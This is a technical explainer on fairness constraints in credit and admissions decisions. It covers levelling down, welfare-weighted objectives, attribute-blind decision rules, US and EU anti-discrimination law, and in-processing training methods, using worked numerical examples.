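A constraint can close a gap by helping the disadvantaged group, harming the advantaged group, or both. Critics call it levelling down when the constraint makes one or both groups worse off. *Fairness May Backfire* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) examines when this happens under the best rule for demographic parity, equal opportunity or false-positive parity. If the bank may use group membership, the rate the constraint targets never falls in the disadvantaged group and never rises in the advantaged one, because the two cutoffs move in opposite directions.

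More loans do not necessarily benefit a group, however. Yang and colleagues also prove that the disadvantaged group's positive predictive value falls or stays the same. In the original version of the running example, where a default costs the bank 1, demographic parity raises group 0's selection rate from 37.5% to 50% but lowers its repayment rate from 65% to 60%. If a default also costs the borrower 1, group 0's average benefit falls from 0.1125 to 0.1000. Group 1's falls from 0.3125 to 0.3000, and the bank loses as well, even though the constraint equalises selection rates as intended.

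The guarantee about rates disappears if the bank may not use group membership. Suppose there are 100 applicants in each group, and the bank can tell only three types apart:

| Type | Score | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.90 | 20 | 20 |
| Middling | 0.55 | 20 | 50 |
| Weak | 0.10 | 60 | 30 |

Without a constraint, the bank approves the first two types, 40% of group 0 and 70% of group 1. It could achieve demographic parity by approving the weak applicants as well, at an expected loss of 72. Rejecting the middling applicants costs only 7, so the bank does that, and both selection rates fall to 20%. Half of the group 0 members who would have received a loan lose it because they resemble members of group 1. Yang and colleagues call such people masked candidates. With other distributions, the bank loses least by approving more people of a type common in the disadvantaged group,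 which raises both rates.

Earlier, Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, had found levelling down in a trained support vector machine, a model that separates approvals from rejections with a straight boundary in feature space. Their constraint, a common substitute for demographic parity, limits the covariance between group membership and an applicant's distance from the boundary. They measured a group's welfare by the share of its members approved and tracked how that share changed as they tightened the limit.

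Hu and Chen found that tightening the fairness constraint slightly often moved the decision boundary without changing any decisions, so the model's loss rose and nobody gained. At certain points an applicant's decision did change, sometimes from approval to rejection without anyone else being approved. On US census income data, some stricter constraints left both groups and the decision maker worse off than looser ones did. They conclude that always choosing the "fairer" model violates the Pareto principle, the principle that a planner should prefer whatever everyone prefers.

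This does not contradict the guarantee of Yang and colleagues, because Hu and Chen's model uses one boundary for both groups and constrains distances from it instead of decisions. Moving people who are already approved closer to the boundary can satisfy such a constraint without helping anyone who was rejected.

A constraint can also fail because the regulator misjudges what people value. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, study welfare-equalising constraints, where a regulator assumes a utility for borrowers and requires its average to be equal across groups. Their example has two groups, each with three equally common types of applicant, and a bank that earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 2 from a default.

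| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Approved without a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of repayment, group 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | Types 1 and 2 |
| Probability of repayment, group 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Type 1 |

Everyone in fact values a loan equally, so group 1 is disadvantaged, since only one third of its members get loans, compared with two thirds of group 0. But the regulator imposes equal opportunity, and by that criterion group 1 is advantaged, because all of its repayers get loans and only 6/7 of group 0's do. The bank finds it cheaper to refuse a seventh of group 1's repayers than to lend to the third type in group 0, so the share of group 1's members who get loans falls from 1/3 to 2/7.

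Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the assumed and true utilities agree on which group is disadvantaged. The bank's maximum profit from a group is a concave function of that group's assumed welfare and peaks at the unconstrained level. The most profitable common welfare level lies between the two groups' peaks, so the disadvantaged group's assumed welfare rises. Everyone in that group who had a loan keeps it, and others may gain one, so the group is at least as well off by the true measure.

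The constraint can therefore help even if the regulator is somewhat wrong about utilities. If each person's assumed utility is within a factor k of the true one, the constraint helps as long as the groups' assumed welfare differs by a factor of more than k². In the running example, the selection rates differ by a factor of 1.67, so demographic parity still helps if the regulator's assumed utilities are wrong by a factor of up to 1.29.

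The argument also requires that a loan harms nobody in expectation. Ben-Porat et al. say that this condition can be relaxed, but it matters in the running example. If default harms a borrower as much as repayment helps, group 0 is disadvantaged on both measures, yet demographic parity reduces its benefit, because the new borrowers have scores between 0.4 and 0.5 and so are harmed in expectation.

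### Putting equity into the objective

The alternative is to maximise social welfare directly. In welfare economics, a planner maximises a weighted sum of individual utilities. Equal weights give the utilitarian sum associated with Jeremy Bentham, and putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives Rawls's maximin.

Hu and Chen also ask which weights would make a given set of decisions optimal. A person's implied weight is inversely proportional to what they gain from approval. *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification* (Hu and Chen, 2018) applies this to income. Suppose a model ranks a rich and a poor applicant equally, but the loan is worth four times as much to the poor one. A planner would be indifferent between them only if the rich applicant's welfare had four times the weight.

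A fairness constraint also implies values, which we can work out from its multiplier. In the original running example, the multiplier for demographic parity is λ = 0.1, so the bank behaves as if each loan to group 0 were worth 0.2 more and each loan to group 1 were worth 0.2 less. Many people would accept the bonus for group 0, but the deduction for group 1 is harder to defend because it treats a loan to a member of that group as a harm in itself.

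*Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2018) uses an objective without such a deduction. Its planner admits a fixed number of students to a college and values both their expected performance and the number admitted from a disadvantaged group. The best policy ranks applicants within each group by the most accurate prediction and chooses how many to admit from each. This again gives each group a cutoff, so the planner's concern for equity changes the cutoffs but not the prediction model.

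The same approach leads to different decisions when the number of places is not fixed. If the bank values each loan to group 0 at an extra 0.2, it lowers that group's cutoff to 0.4 and leaves group 1's at 0.5.

| | Demographic parity | Bonus of 0.2 | Bonus of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoffs (group 0, group 1) | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.5 |
| Selection rates | 50%, 50% | 50%, 62.5% | 62.5%, 62.5% |
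| Bank's utility, without the bonus | 0.2000 | 0.2063 | 0.1875 |

With the smaller bonus, group 0 gets the same loans as under demographic parity, group 1 gets more, and the bank earns more. The only reason to choose demographic parity instead is an objection to the remaining gap itself. The larger bonus closes the gap without refusing anyone in group 1 who would otherwise get a loan, but it costs the bank twice as much as demographic parity. Under a binding quota the conflict is unavoidable, because every extra place for one group comes from the other.

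*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar objection to causal fairness criteria, which restrict, for example, how a person's race may influence a decision, directly or through other features. The paper proves that for almost every distribution of applicants, the policies that satisfy such criteria are Pareto-dominated. In college admissions, this means there is another policy that everyone who values academic preparation and diversity would prefer, whatever relative weight they give to the two. One prominent causal criterion even requires the college to admit all applicants with the same probability. The theorem does not apply to demographic parity or equal opportunity, which a separate cutoff for each group can satisfy.

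In *Learning to be fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) propose asking people what they want before choosing a policy. Their example is a government that pays for rides to court for people who might otherwise miss their hearings. If one racial group lives further from the court, a fair-sounding rule of equal spending per group can reduce the total number of rides and lead to more penalties for missed hearings. They therefore ask stakeholders how they would trade off equal spending against court appearances, and an algorithm learns the policy that best fits the answers.

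Moving fairness into the objective does not by itself prevent levelling down. *Toward a Fairness-Aware Scoring System for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) adds group fairness to a social welfare function but measures it by differences between groups in selection or error rates. A penalty on these differences rewards harming the better-off group, just as a constraint does. To protect people, the objective must value benefits to them rather than the absence of a difference.

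### The case for keeping constraints

Constraints fit the idea that people have a right to fair treatment, since the strength of a right should not depend on the bank's profit margin. A fairness term in the objective allows any disparity that is profitable enough. If the bank's profits and losses per loan were ten times as large, at 10 and −10, the bonus of 0.2 would lower group 0's cutoff only from 0.5 to 0.49, whereas demographic parity would still require cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.6.

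Constraints are also easier to impose from outside. Ben-Porat et al. point out that a constraint separates the regulator's demands from the firm's own goal, so the firm can go on maximising revenue. Including equity in the objective suits a government agency that wants to pursue it. A private bank told to give weight to equity would have little reason to comply, and an inspector could not easily tell from its decisions whether it had complied.

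The third argument is that people can agree on a limit without agreeing on an exchange rate between profit and fairness. Hertweck and her co-authors note that it is hard to weight the two in a combined objective before anyone knows how large the trade-off is, so they prefer to compute the Pareto frontier first and choose from it. But a binding limit still implies an exchange rate, given by its multiplier. A regulator who sets a limit without looking at the multiplier may demand a very expensive improvement in fairness in one market and forgo a cheap one in another.

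None of these arguments requires the constraint to be an equality, because a minimum average benefit for each group is also a limit that profit cannot override. In the version of the running example with decision-subject utilities, a minimum of 0.1 cost the bank 0.002 per applicant and did not affect group 1, while requiring equality cost it 0.060. But the minimum is harder to enforce than demographic parity, because the regulator needs data on repayment and has to decide how much a default harms the borrower.

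## Decision rules that may not use group membership, and what the law allows

The rules in the previous sections use each applicant's group to choose a cutoff. Many decision makers are not allowed to do this, or do not know each applicant's group. They can still use group data from past applicants to design an attribute-blind rule, which takes only an applicant's other features as input.

### The best attribute-blind rule

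From here on, x excludes group membership, and p(x) is the probability of repayment among everyone with features x, whatever their group. Let g(x) be the probability that a person with these features belongs to group 1. Group 1's selection rate is then E[d(x)g(x)]/n_1 and group 0's is E[d(x)(1 − g(x))]/n_0, where n_a is again the share of applicants in group a. The gap between them is E[d(x)w(x)], with

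w(x) = g(x)/n_1 − (1 − g(x))/n_0.

The gap is still linear in d, so the multiplier argument works as before, and the bank approves whenever αp(x) + β > λw(x). If it maximises accuracy, this means

p(x) > 1/2 + (λ/2)·[g(x)/n_1 − (1 − g(x))/n_0].

Zeng and colleagues prove that the best blind rule has this form for any linear criterion, with the appropriate weight w(x). Under demographic parity, the cutoff is the average of the two group cutoffs for the same λ, weighted by the applicant's probability of belonging to each group, so it rises steadily with the probability of belonging to group 1. If the features carry no information about group membership, g(x) equals n_1 and the cutoff stays at 1/2.

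For equal opportunity, the weight depends on the probability that the applicant belongs to a group and would repay. The bank therefore has to estimate repayment separately for each group, even though it is not allowed to use the applicant's group to decide.

Yang and colleagues extend the result to several attributes. Under demographic parity, each combination of attributes has its own adjustment, and an applicant's cutoff moves by the average of these adjustments, weighted by the applicant's probability of belonging to each combination. Suppose the adjustments are −0.10 for Black women, −0.04 for Black men, +0.02 for white women and +0.12 for white men. An applicant whose probabilities of belonging to these groups, given their features, are 50%, 20%, 20% and 10% has a cutoff 0.042 below the usual one.

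Chen and colleagues' bias score identifies the applicants whose decisions change. A bank that knows each applicant's group first changes the decisions for those closest to the cutoff, but a bank that doesn't know the group also considers how sure it is of each applicant's group. If the two groups are the same size, this second bank will reject an applicant with a score of 0.55 who is 90% likely to belong to group 1 before one with a score of 0.52 who is only 55% likely to.

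### What blindness costs

Suppose the bank in the running example sees only the score, and knowing the group would not change that score. Scores run from 0 to 0.8 in group 0 and from 0.2 to 1 in group 1. Applicants who score between 0.2 and 0.8 are equally likely to belong to either group, so changing decisions about them does not change the gap between the groups. The bank can narrow the gap only by changing decisions below 0.2 or above 0.8, where the score reveals the group. Under demographic parity, the best blind rule approves only scores from 0.1 to 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.8 and above 0.9.

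Now suppose the bank also knows each applicant's neighbourhood. In each group, 90% of people live in a neighbourhood typical of their group, but knowing the neighbourhood adds nothing to the prediction of repayment. The bank can then use a cutoff of 0.375 in neighbourhoods typical of group 0 and 0.625 in those typical of group 1.

| | Group known | Score and neighbourhood | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
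| Utility under demographic parity | 0.2000 | 0.1930 | 0.1250 |
| Loss from closing the gap completely | 0.0125 | 0.0195 | 0.0875 |
| Loss from narrowing it from 25 to 20 points | 0.0005 | 0.0008 | 0.0155 |

The score-only rule and the group-aware rule each change one in eight decisions in each group, but each change under the score-only rule reduces utility by seven times as much on average. The score-only rule is also unfair within both groups. In group 1, for example, it rejects applicants with a score of 0.85 and approves others with 0.55.

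The neighbourhood rule loses much less utility, but it harms some of the people the constraint is meant to help. Members of group 0 who live in a neighbourhood typical of group 1 face a cutoff of 0.625 instead of 0.5.

A blind rule, which may not use group membership, can never do better than the best aware rule on the same features, because an aware rule can always ignore the group. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, prove a stronger result for constraints on selection rates. An aware rule can select the same share of each group as any blind rule while choosing the highest-scoring members of each group. The blind rule is less accurate unless it already selects the same people.

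The comparison assumes that the bank knows the true scores and that both lenders have the same features apart from group membership. A lender that ignores group membership but has good data on spending can outperform one that uses group membership but lacks that data.

The difference disappears when the group can be inferred exactly from the other features, because any rule that uses the group can then be rewritten to use those features instead. Lipton and his co-authors point out that this gives designers an incentive to add features, such as the neighbourhood in the example, that predict group membership even if they do not predict the outcome.

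### Sorting people by proxies

Lipton and his co-authors studied "disparate learning processes", training methods that use group membership to fit a model but do not give it to the model as an input. They simulated a company that had hired people only on work experience, with men averaging 11 years and women 5. The data also recorded hair length, which was greater among women but had played no part in hiring. One such method, published by Zafar and colleagues in 2017, nearly equalised the hiring rates of men and women by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have got them the job.

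No employer would knowingly use hair length, so the researchers repeated the test with about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate. To simulate past discrimination, the researchers changed a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections before training. Features such as country and research interests predicted gender only slightly better than chance.

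Without a constraint, the model's admission rate for women was 71.4% of the rate for men. The blind method could raise this to 77.6% at most. It changed 43 admissions to rejections, including those of five women whose other features resembled those of male applicants. Separate cutoffs for men and women raised the ratio to 78.3% with no loss of accuracy, and to about 100% with a loss of less than one percentage point. With separate cutoffs, keeping or lowering the women's cutoff also guarantees that no woman loses her place.

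*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) takes the criticism further. In its account of the admissions case, the blind method favoured applicants in sub-fields that more women had historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. A university that used this method would penalise women for entering the fields that have the fewest of them.

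These results count against blind methods that aim at equal selection rates, but they don't show that group-specific cutoffs are acceptable. Someone who thinks that race should never affect a decision may prefer a less accurate rule that doesn't use race. But the hair-length example is awkward for that position, because the rule in it rewards people for resembling women.

### A blind model that behaved like separate cutoffs

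Wilms and Heitz studied what a blind model, one that does not take group membership as an input, does when its training rewards both accuracy and equal selection rates. The task was to predict from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The model came from PF-SMG, a method by Liu and Vicente that searches for the best trade-offs between prediction loss and an approximation of the selection-rate gap.

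For comparison, Wilms and Heitz trained an ordinary logistic regression on 5,000 people, also without group membership as an input, and applied 10,000 pairs of group-specific cutoffs to its scores. They tested both approaches on another 40,222 people. To examine the PF-SMG models' decisions, they sorted people into 25 bands by logistic-regression score and, within each band, calculated the share of each group that the model selected.

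The most accurate PF-SMG model had roughly the same cutoff for both groups. A model with a gap of only five percentage points had a lower effective cutoff for one group and a higher one for the other, much like the best pair of explicit cutoffs. It treated the groups differently even though group membership was not one of its inputs.

PF-SMG's cutoffs were blurred, though, so it selected some people and rejected others with similar scores in the same group. The best rule that cannot use group membership would also look blurred in this test, because its cutoff varies with the probability that a person belongs to each group. But the most accurate model was blurred too, even though the fairness requirement played no part in it. Some of the blurring must therefore come from the training method, so missing group information cannot explain all of the accuracy that PF-SMG lost relative to explicit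 cutoffs.

Wilms and Heitz call the observation anecdotal, though they expect it to hold for other methods that search for the best trade-offs. One example refutes the idea that removing group membership from the inputs prevents group-specific cutoffs, but it doesn't show how often such cutoffs arise. That depends on how well the other features predict group membership. In the admissions data, where they predicted it poorly, the blind method could not get close to equal rates.

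### Legal tests as parts of the problem

Discrimination law in the United States and the European Union restricts different parts of the optimisation problem.

| Question for the court | US term | EU term | Part of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the decision maker treat someone worse because of their group? | Disparate treatment | Direct discrimination | Permitted inputs |
| Does a neutral rule put a group at a disadvantage? | Disparate impact | Indirect discrimination | Fairness constraint |
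| Does the rule serve a legitimate purpose? | Business necessity | Legitimate aim | Objective |
| Could another rule serve it with less inequality? | Less discriminatory alternative | Necessity | Pareto frontier |

In US employment law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact. A 1991 amendment forbids employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. For such tests, the law therefore rules out the aware solution to the demographic-parity problem, which sets a separate threshold for each group.

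Because courts are public bodies, any race-specific cutoffs they used for pretrial detention would also have to satisfy strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The Supreme Court applied that test in 2023 when it ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

Disparate treatment does not correspond exactly to a restriction on inputs, because the legal concept also covers intentional discrimination through a proxy. Lipton and his co-authors give literacy tests for voters as an example. They argue that a blind rule that reconstructs group membership from other features should be as legally suspect as one that uses it directly. They call the technical criteria "treatment parity" and "impact parity" to distinguish them from the legal concepts, since a rule can satisfy the criteria and still break the law.

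Defenders of blind methods can appeal to *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The Supreme Court held that the city of New Haven could not discard the results of a promotion test because too few Black candidates had passed, unless it had strong evidence that using the results would be unlawful. But the Court did not object to an employer considering, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Training a model with group data and then applying it without that data resembles designing such a test. It is unclear how far this reasoning protects a model that has learned to favour long hair.

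Disparate impact law also differs from a fairness constraint, which caps the gap between groups however much utility is lost. Under Title VII, a plaintiff must first show that a practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity, but the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. A lawful practice can therefore have a larger gap than an unlawful one. The 80% rule is a guideline for deciding which disparities deserve attention, not a cap.

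### The dispute over credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, said that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes the Trump administration's effort to end this approach across the government. On 23 April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The order could not repeal Title VII or stop private plaintiffs from suing under it.

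The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, published a rule in April 2026 stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does not allow an effects test. The rule took effect on 21 July. According to WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*, the bureau argues that the Act's wording, unlike that of some other discrimination laws, does not provide for such a test. The bureau adopted the rule as proposed despite receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

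The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, through which lenders could direct credit to disadvantaged groups. It therefore both removes a constraint and narrows the permitted inputs. If this were the only law that applied, a lender could solve the unconstrained blind problem and use one cutoff on p(x) for everyone, however large the gap between groups, though it still could not choose a feature in order to exclude a group.

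Civil rights groups are challenging the rule in court. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*), in the second such case (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). The courts may reject the bureau's reading of the law, because since 2024 federal courts have interpreted ambiguous statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies.

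Other laws still apply to lenders. In 2015, the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. Some states have their own rules, and a lenders' association has sued to block New Jersey's. The association argues that the rule pushes its members towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

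The mathematics supports part of the association's argument. Using a separate cutoff for each group reduces a gap in selection rates with the least loss of utility, so a lender under pressure to reduce the gap has a reason to use race. But the lender can also narrow the gap with a blind rule, usually with a greater loss of utility, or collect better information about repayment. The disagreement is then about whether choosing a blind rule for its effect on racial disparities is race-conscious in the sense the law forbids.

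### Less discriminatory alternatives

A court that uses the Pareto frontier to look for a less discriminatory alternative should use the blind frontier, which includes only rules that don't use group membership. The frontier that Wilms and Heitz describe also includes rules that do. A lender may be far from that frontier and still have no lawful alternative, if only a rule that uses group membership could do better. The blind frontier depends on the features available. In the running example, narrowing the gap from 25 to 20 percentage points lowers the bank's utility by 0.0005 per applicant when the bank knows the group, 0.0008 when it knows the neighbourhood and 0.0155 when it sees only the score. A court might call the first two losses negligible, but the third is 7% of the bank's utility.

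The court also has to decide how much utility an alternative may sacrifice. If it may sacrifice none, a bank that maximises utility with accurate scores will always win, since every rule that makes different decisions earns less. In practice, an alternative may narrow the gap between groups with little or no loss of utility, because real models' scores are only estimates and models with similar accuracy can produce different gaps.

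Anyone who knows which past applicants repaid can construct a lending rule that would have been both more profitable and more equal, but no lender could have identified that rule at the time. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) argue in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a definition of such an algorithm therefore cannot be purely numerical and needs a standard of reasonableness.

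A plaintiff also rarely has the lender's data or computing power. Wilms and Heitz describe a method by Cen and colleagues (2025) for testing whether an alternative exists. It needs only test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of data the lender used. The method relies on scaling laws, which predict how a model's performance changes with its size and the amount of data, so it is better suited than the theoretical frontier to assessing what a lender could actually have built.

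### European Union law

EU directives define direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. With some exceptions, notably for age, a business reason is not a defence. Accurate statistics are not a defence either. In 2011 the Court of Justice struck down a provision that had let insurers use actuarial data to charge men and women different premiums. EU law permits positive action for disadvantaged groups within limits, so it allows some group-aware rules.

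Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts members of a group at a particular disadvantage. The decision maker can justify the criterion by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The criterion is not necessary if another rule would serve the aim as well with less disadvantage, so justifying it includes searching for alternatives.

It is sometimes unclear whether using a proxy for group membership is direct or indirect discrimination. The Court of Justice has treated refusing to hire someone because she is pregnant as direct discrimination, since it can happen only to women. The answer is less obvious for a decision based on neighbourhood, when neighbourhood matches ethnicity 90% of the time. Wilms and Heitz raise the same question about models such as the one PF-SMG produced. If group-specific cutoffs are direct discrimination,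 a blind model that reproduces them may be too, and a court could then no longer tell which legal test applies from the model's inputs alone.

Data protection law may also leave a lender unable to measure the gap it is supposed to avoid, because the General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health. The AI Act of 2024 lets developers of high-risk systems, including credit scoring, process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data would not suffice. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. The European Commission later proposed extending this exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, and the EU amended the Act in 2026.

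This exception fits the attribute-blind problem, in which the designer needs group data to estimate g(x) and measure the gap, but the finished rule does not use that data. The exception does not authorise a lender to set cutoffs by ethnicity, which discrimination law still governs.

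## In-processing: imposing the constraint while the model is trained

So far, we have assumed that the bank knows the true score p(x) and can choose any decision rule. A real bank has only a sample of past applicants and must pick its rule from a family of models, such as logistic regressions or decision trees. In-processing methods build the fairness constraint into this choice.

When the bank must choose from a limited family of models, the exchange argument for a cutoff in each group no longer works. For example, a bank whose model draws a straight boundary through the feature space cannot swap the decisions on two applicants without moving the boundary for others. The best fair rule in the family may therefore differ from the best unconstrained model with new cutoffs, so the bank may do better by searching for it directly.

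### The problem on a sample

Suppose the bank has records of N past applicants, with features x_i, group A_i and outcome Y_i. It replaces each expectation with an average over the records:

maximise (1/N) Σ d(x_i)(αY_i + β) subject to |Ĝ(d)| ≤ δ,

where Ĝ(d) is the gap between the groups in the sample. The bank no longer needs p(x), because αY + β averages αp(x) + β among people with features x. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, also add a margin to the tolerance, since even a rule that is fair in the population will show some gap in a sample.

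Most models compute an output f(x) and approve when it is positive. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2019) explains why this makes utility and the gap hard to optimise. A small change in the model's parameters usually moves nobody across the boundary, so both quantities stay the same, which gives an optimiser no direction to follow. When somebody does cross, both jump. They are also not convex functions of the parameters, so a search can get stuck at a solution that is only locally optimal. Exact search with mixed-integer programming is possible but slow on large datasets, as *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes.

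### Smooth stand-ins for the constraint

The usual remedy for the utility part is a smooth loss. Logistic regression uses log(1 + e^(−f)) for people who repaid and log(1 + e^f) for people who defaulted, so the loss falls steadily as the output moves in the right direction. Zafar and his co-authors do something similar for the constraint. They replace the gap in selection rates with the covariance that Hu and Chen also used, between group membership and the distance from the decision boundary,

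(1/N) Σ (A_i − n_1) f(x_i),

and require it to lie between −c and c. Here n_1 is the share of applicants in group 1. For a linear model, f(x) is proportional to the signed distance from the boundary, so the covariance is linear in the parameters. The whole problem is then convex, and standard software finds the global optimum.

In a simulation with 4,000 people, a logistic regression without the constraint selected 33% of one group and 74% of the other. Lowering c rotated the boundary until the rates were 50% and 51%, while accuracy fell from 87% to 74%.

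The covariance equals n_0·n_1 times the difference between the groups' average outputs. The constraint therefore equalises the averages, whereas demographic parity requires the same share of each group to have an output above zero. Suppose half of group 0 has a score of 0.7 and half has 0.3, while 80% of group 1 has 0.6 and 20% has 0.165. A logistic regression that fits these scores perfectly has an average output of zero in both groups, so the covariance is zero. But with a cutoff of 0.5, the bank approves 50% of group 0 and 80% of group 1.

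Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that zero covariance does not guarantee equal selection rates. Equal rates do not always imply a covariance near zero either, although they say that they do. For example, if the bank approves half of each group, and the approved members of group 1 are further above the boundary, the covariance is positive. A strict limit on covariance would then force the bank to change a rule that already satisfies demographic parity.

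The constraints on error rates use a covariance computed only from the people the model gets wrong, such as approved applicants who default. These constraints are not convex, so a heuristic can handle them but is not guaranteed to find the best trade-off. The paper offers no efficient version of the constraints for equal positive predictive values or false omission rates.

The same tools solve the reverse problem, in which the bank minimises the covariance while keeping its loss within a factor of 1 + γ of the minimum. This resembles the legal search for a less discriminatory alternative, with γ as the increase in loss a court might consider reasonable. The bank can also limit the loss for each person separately, to protect applicants whom the unconstrained model would have approved.

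### When a stand-in leads to the right rule

Song and his co-authors ask when a model trained on surrogate functions makes the same decisions as the best rule for the true objective. They study the penalty version of the problem, with a fixed λ.

Take the logistic loss with the covariance as the penalty, and consider people whose features give them a probability p of repaying and a probability g of belonging to group 1. Their average penalised loss is

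log(1 + e^f) − S·f, where S = p − λ(g − n_1).

This is smallest when 1/(1 + e^(−f)), the model's estimated score, equals S. The model approves when f is positive, which means S > 1/2, or

p > 1/2 + λ(g − n_1).

The best attribute-blind rule under demographic parity has the same form, with λ/(2n_0·n_1) as the multiplier instead of λ. So the covariance works well as a penalty, even though it measures the gap poorly.

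The general condition concerns slopes at f = 0, the boundary between approval and rejection. If the combined loss slopes downwards there, the minimum lies on the side of approval. The stand-ins are therefore right if the slope is negative exactly when approval raises the true penalised objective. For convex losses, the paper reduces this to three equations and inequalities in the slopes of four curves, the loss for each outcome and the fairness term for each group. Under demographic parity:

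- The loss for repayers must have a lower slope than the loss for defaulters.
- The difference between those two slopes must equal the difference between the slopes of the two fairness terms.
- For someone exactly at the unconstrained cutoff, whose features say nothing about their group, the slopes of the loss and the penalty must balance.

If only the second condition fails, and it fails because the fairness terms are on the wrong scale, the model is still optimal, but for a different λ. This does little harm if the bank chooses λ by looking at the resulting gap.

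The result also requires that a minimum exists, which for the logistic loss means that S must lie between 0 and 1 for everyone. In the running example, scores run from 0 to 0.8 in group 0 and from 0.2 to 1 in group 1. If the model can use group membership, S is p + λ/2 in group 0 and p − λ/2 in group 1. With λ = 0.2, S runs from 0.1 to 0.9 in both groups, so the selection rates are equal and the model reproduces the optimal cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.6. Above λ = 0.4, S is negative for the lowest-scoring applicants in group 1. The optimiser can then reduce the loss without limit by pushing their outputs towards minus infinity, so no best model exists.

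Song and colleagues found a similar breakdown in 150,000 consumer credit records, where a positive decision flagged a borrower as likely to default. They trained a support vector machine, which uses a different loss, and penalised the gap in true positive rates between people under 25 and everyone else. The gap was 12.7 percentage points without a penalty and 0.15 points at λ = 0.9, with almost no change in the cost of errors. At λ = 2 it was 48.9 points. The slope of the fairness term grows in proportion to λ, but the slope of the loss is bounded, so beyond some λ the loss can no longer offset the penalty. A bank that raises the penalty to correct an unfair model can therefore make it less fair.

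Training never reaches the exact minimum, so the paper also bounds how far stopping early can leave the true objective from its best value. In the logistic case, this gap is at most the square root of half the gap in the stand-in objective. A model within 0.02 of the smallest penalised loss is therefore within 0.1 of the best true value, on a scale where each wrong decision counts as a half.

These results assume that the model can be any function of the features. With a straight-line boundary, the stand-ins may select the wrong line even when their slopes are right. The results also apply only to a fixed penalty, not to a cap on the covariance. In the example with selection rates of 50% and 80%, a cap has no effect because the unconstrained model already meets it, however tight it is. A covariance penalty is safer, with λ chosen by measuring the actual selection rates.

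### The reductions method

Agarwal and his co-authors use the constraint itself rather than a stand-in. They turn the problem into a series of ordinary training tasks in which each past applicant has one penalty for approval and another for rejection. Any learning method that accepts weighted examples can do these tasks without being modified for fairness.

The method is a game with two players. The learner chooses a classifier, and its opponent sets a multiplier for each constraint. The learner pays its error rate plus the sum, over all constraints, of the multiplier times the violation. For demographic parity, each group has two constraints, which say that its selection rate may be neither too far above nor too far below the overall rate. Each round has four steps:

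1. The learner trains the classifier with the lowest total cost at the current multipliers.
2. The algorithm measures how far this classifier violates each constraint on the sample.
3. The opponent multiplies the weight of each constraint by e^(η × violation), where η is a learning rate, so violated constraints gain weight and satisfied ones lose it. It then rescales the weights to keep the sum of the multipliers below a bound B.
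4. The algorithm averages all classifiers and all multipliers so far, and stops if neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by departing from its average.

In the first round, the two multipliers for each group are equal and cancel out, so the learner trains an unconstrained model. If that model favours group 1, the next round raises the penalty for approvals in group 1 and lowers it for approvals in group 0.

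In the running example, each error has a loss of 1, and this process should settle at the optimal multiplier of 0.1. With groups of equal size, demographic parity then adds 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 to the loss for each approval in group 1 and subtracts 0.2 for each approval in group 0.

| Past applicant | Cost of approving | Cost of rejecting | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, repaid | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
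| Group 1, defaulted | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Group 0, repaid | −0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Group 0, defaulted | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Only the difference between the two costs matters, and that difference is the example's weight. Defaults count for more in group 1, and repayments in group 0. If the family of models is rich enough, this weighting moves the cutoffs to 0.6 and 0.4.

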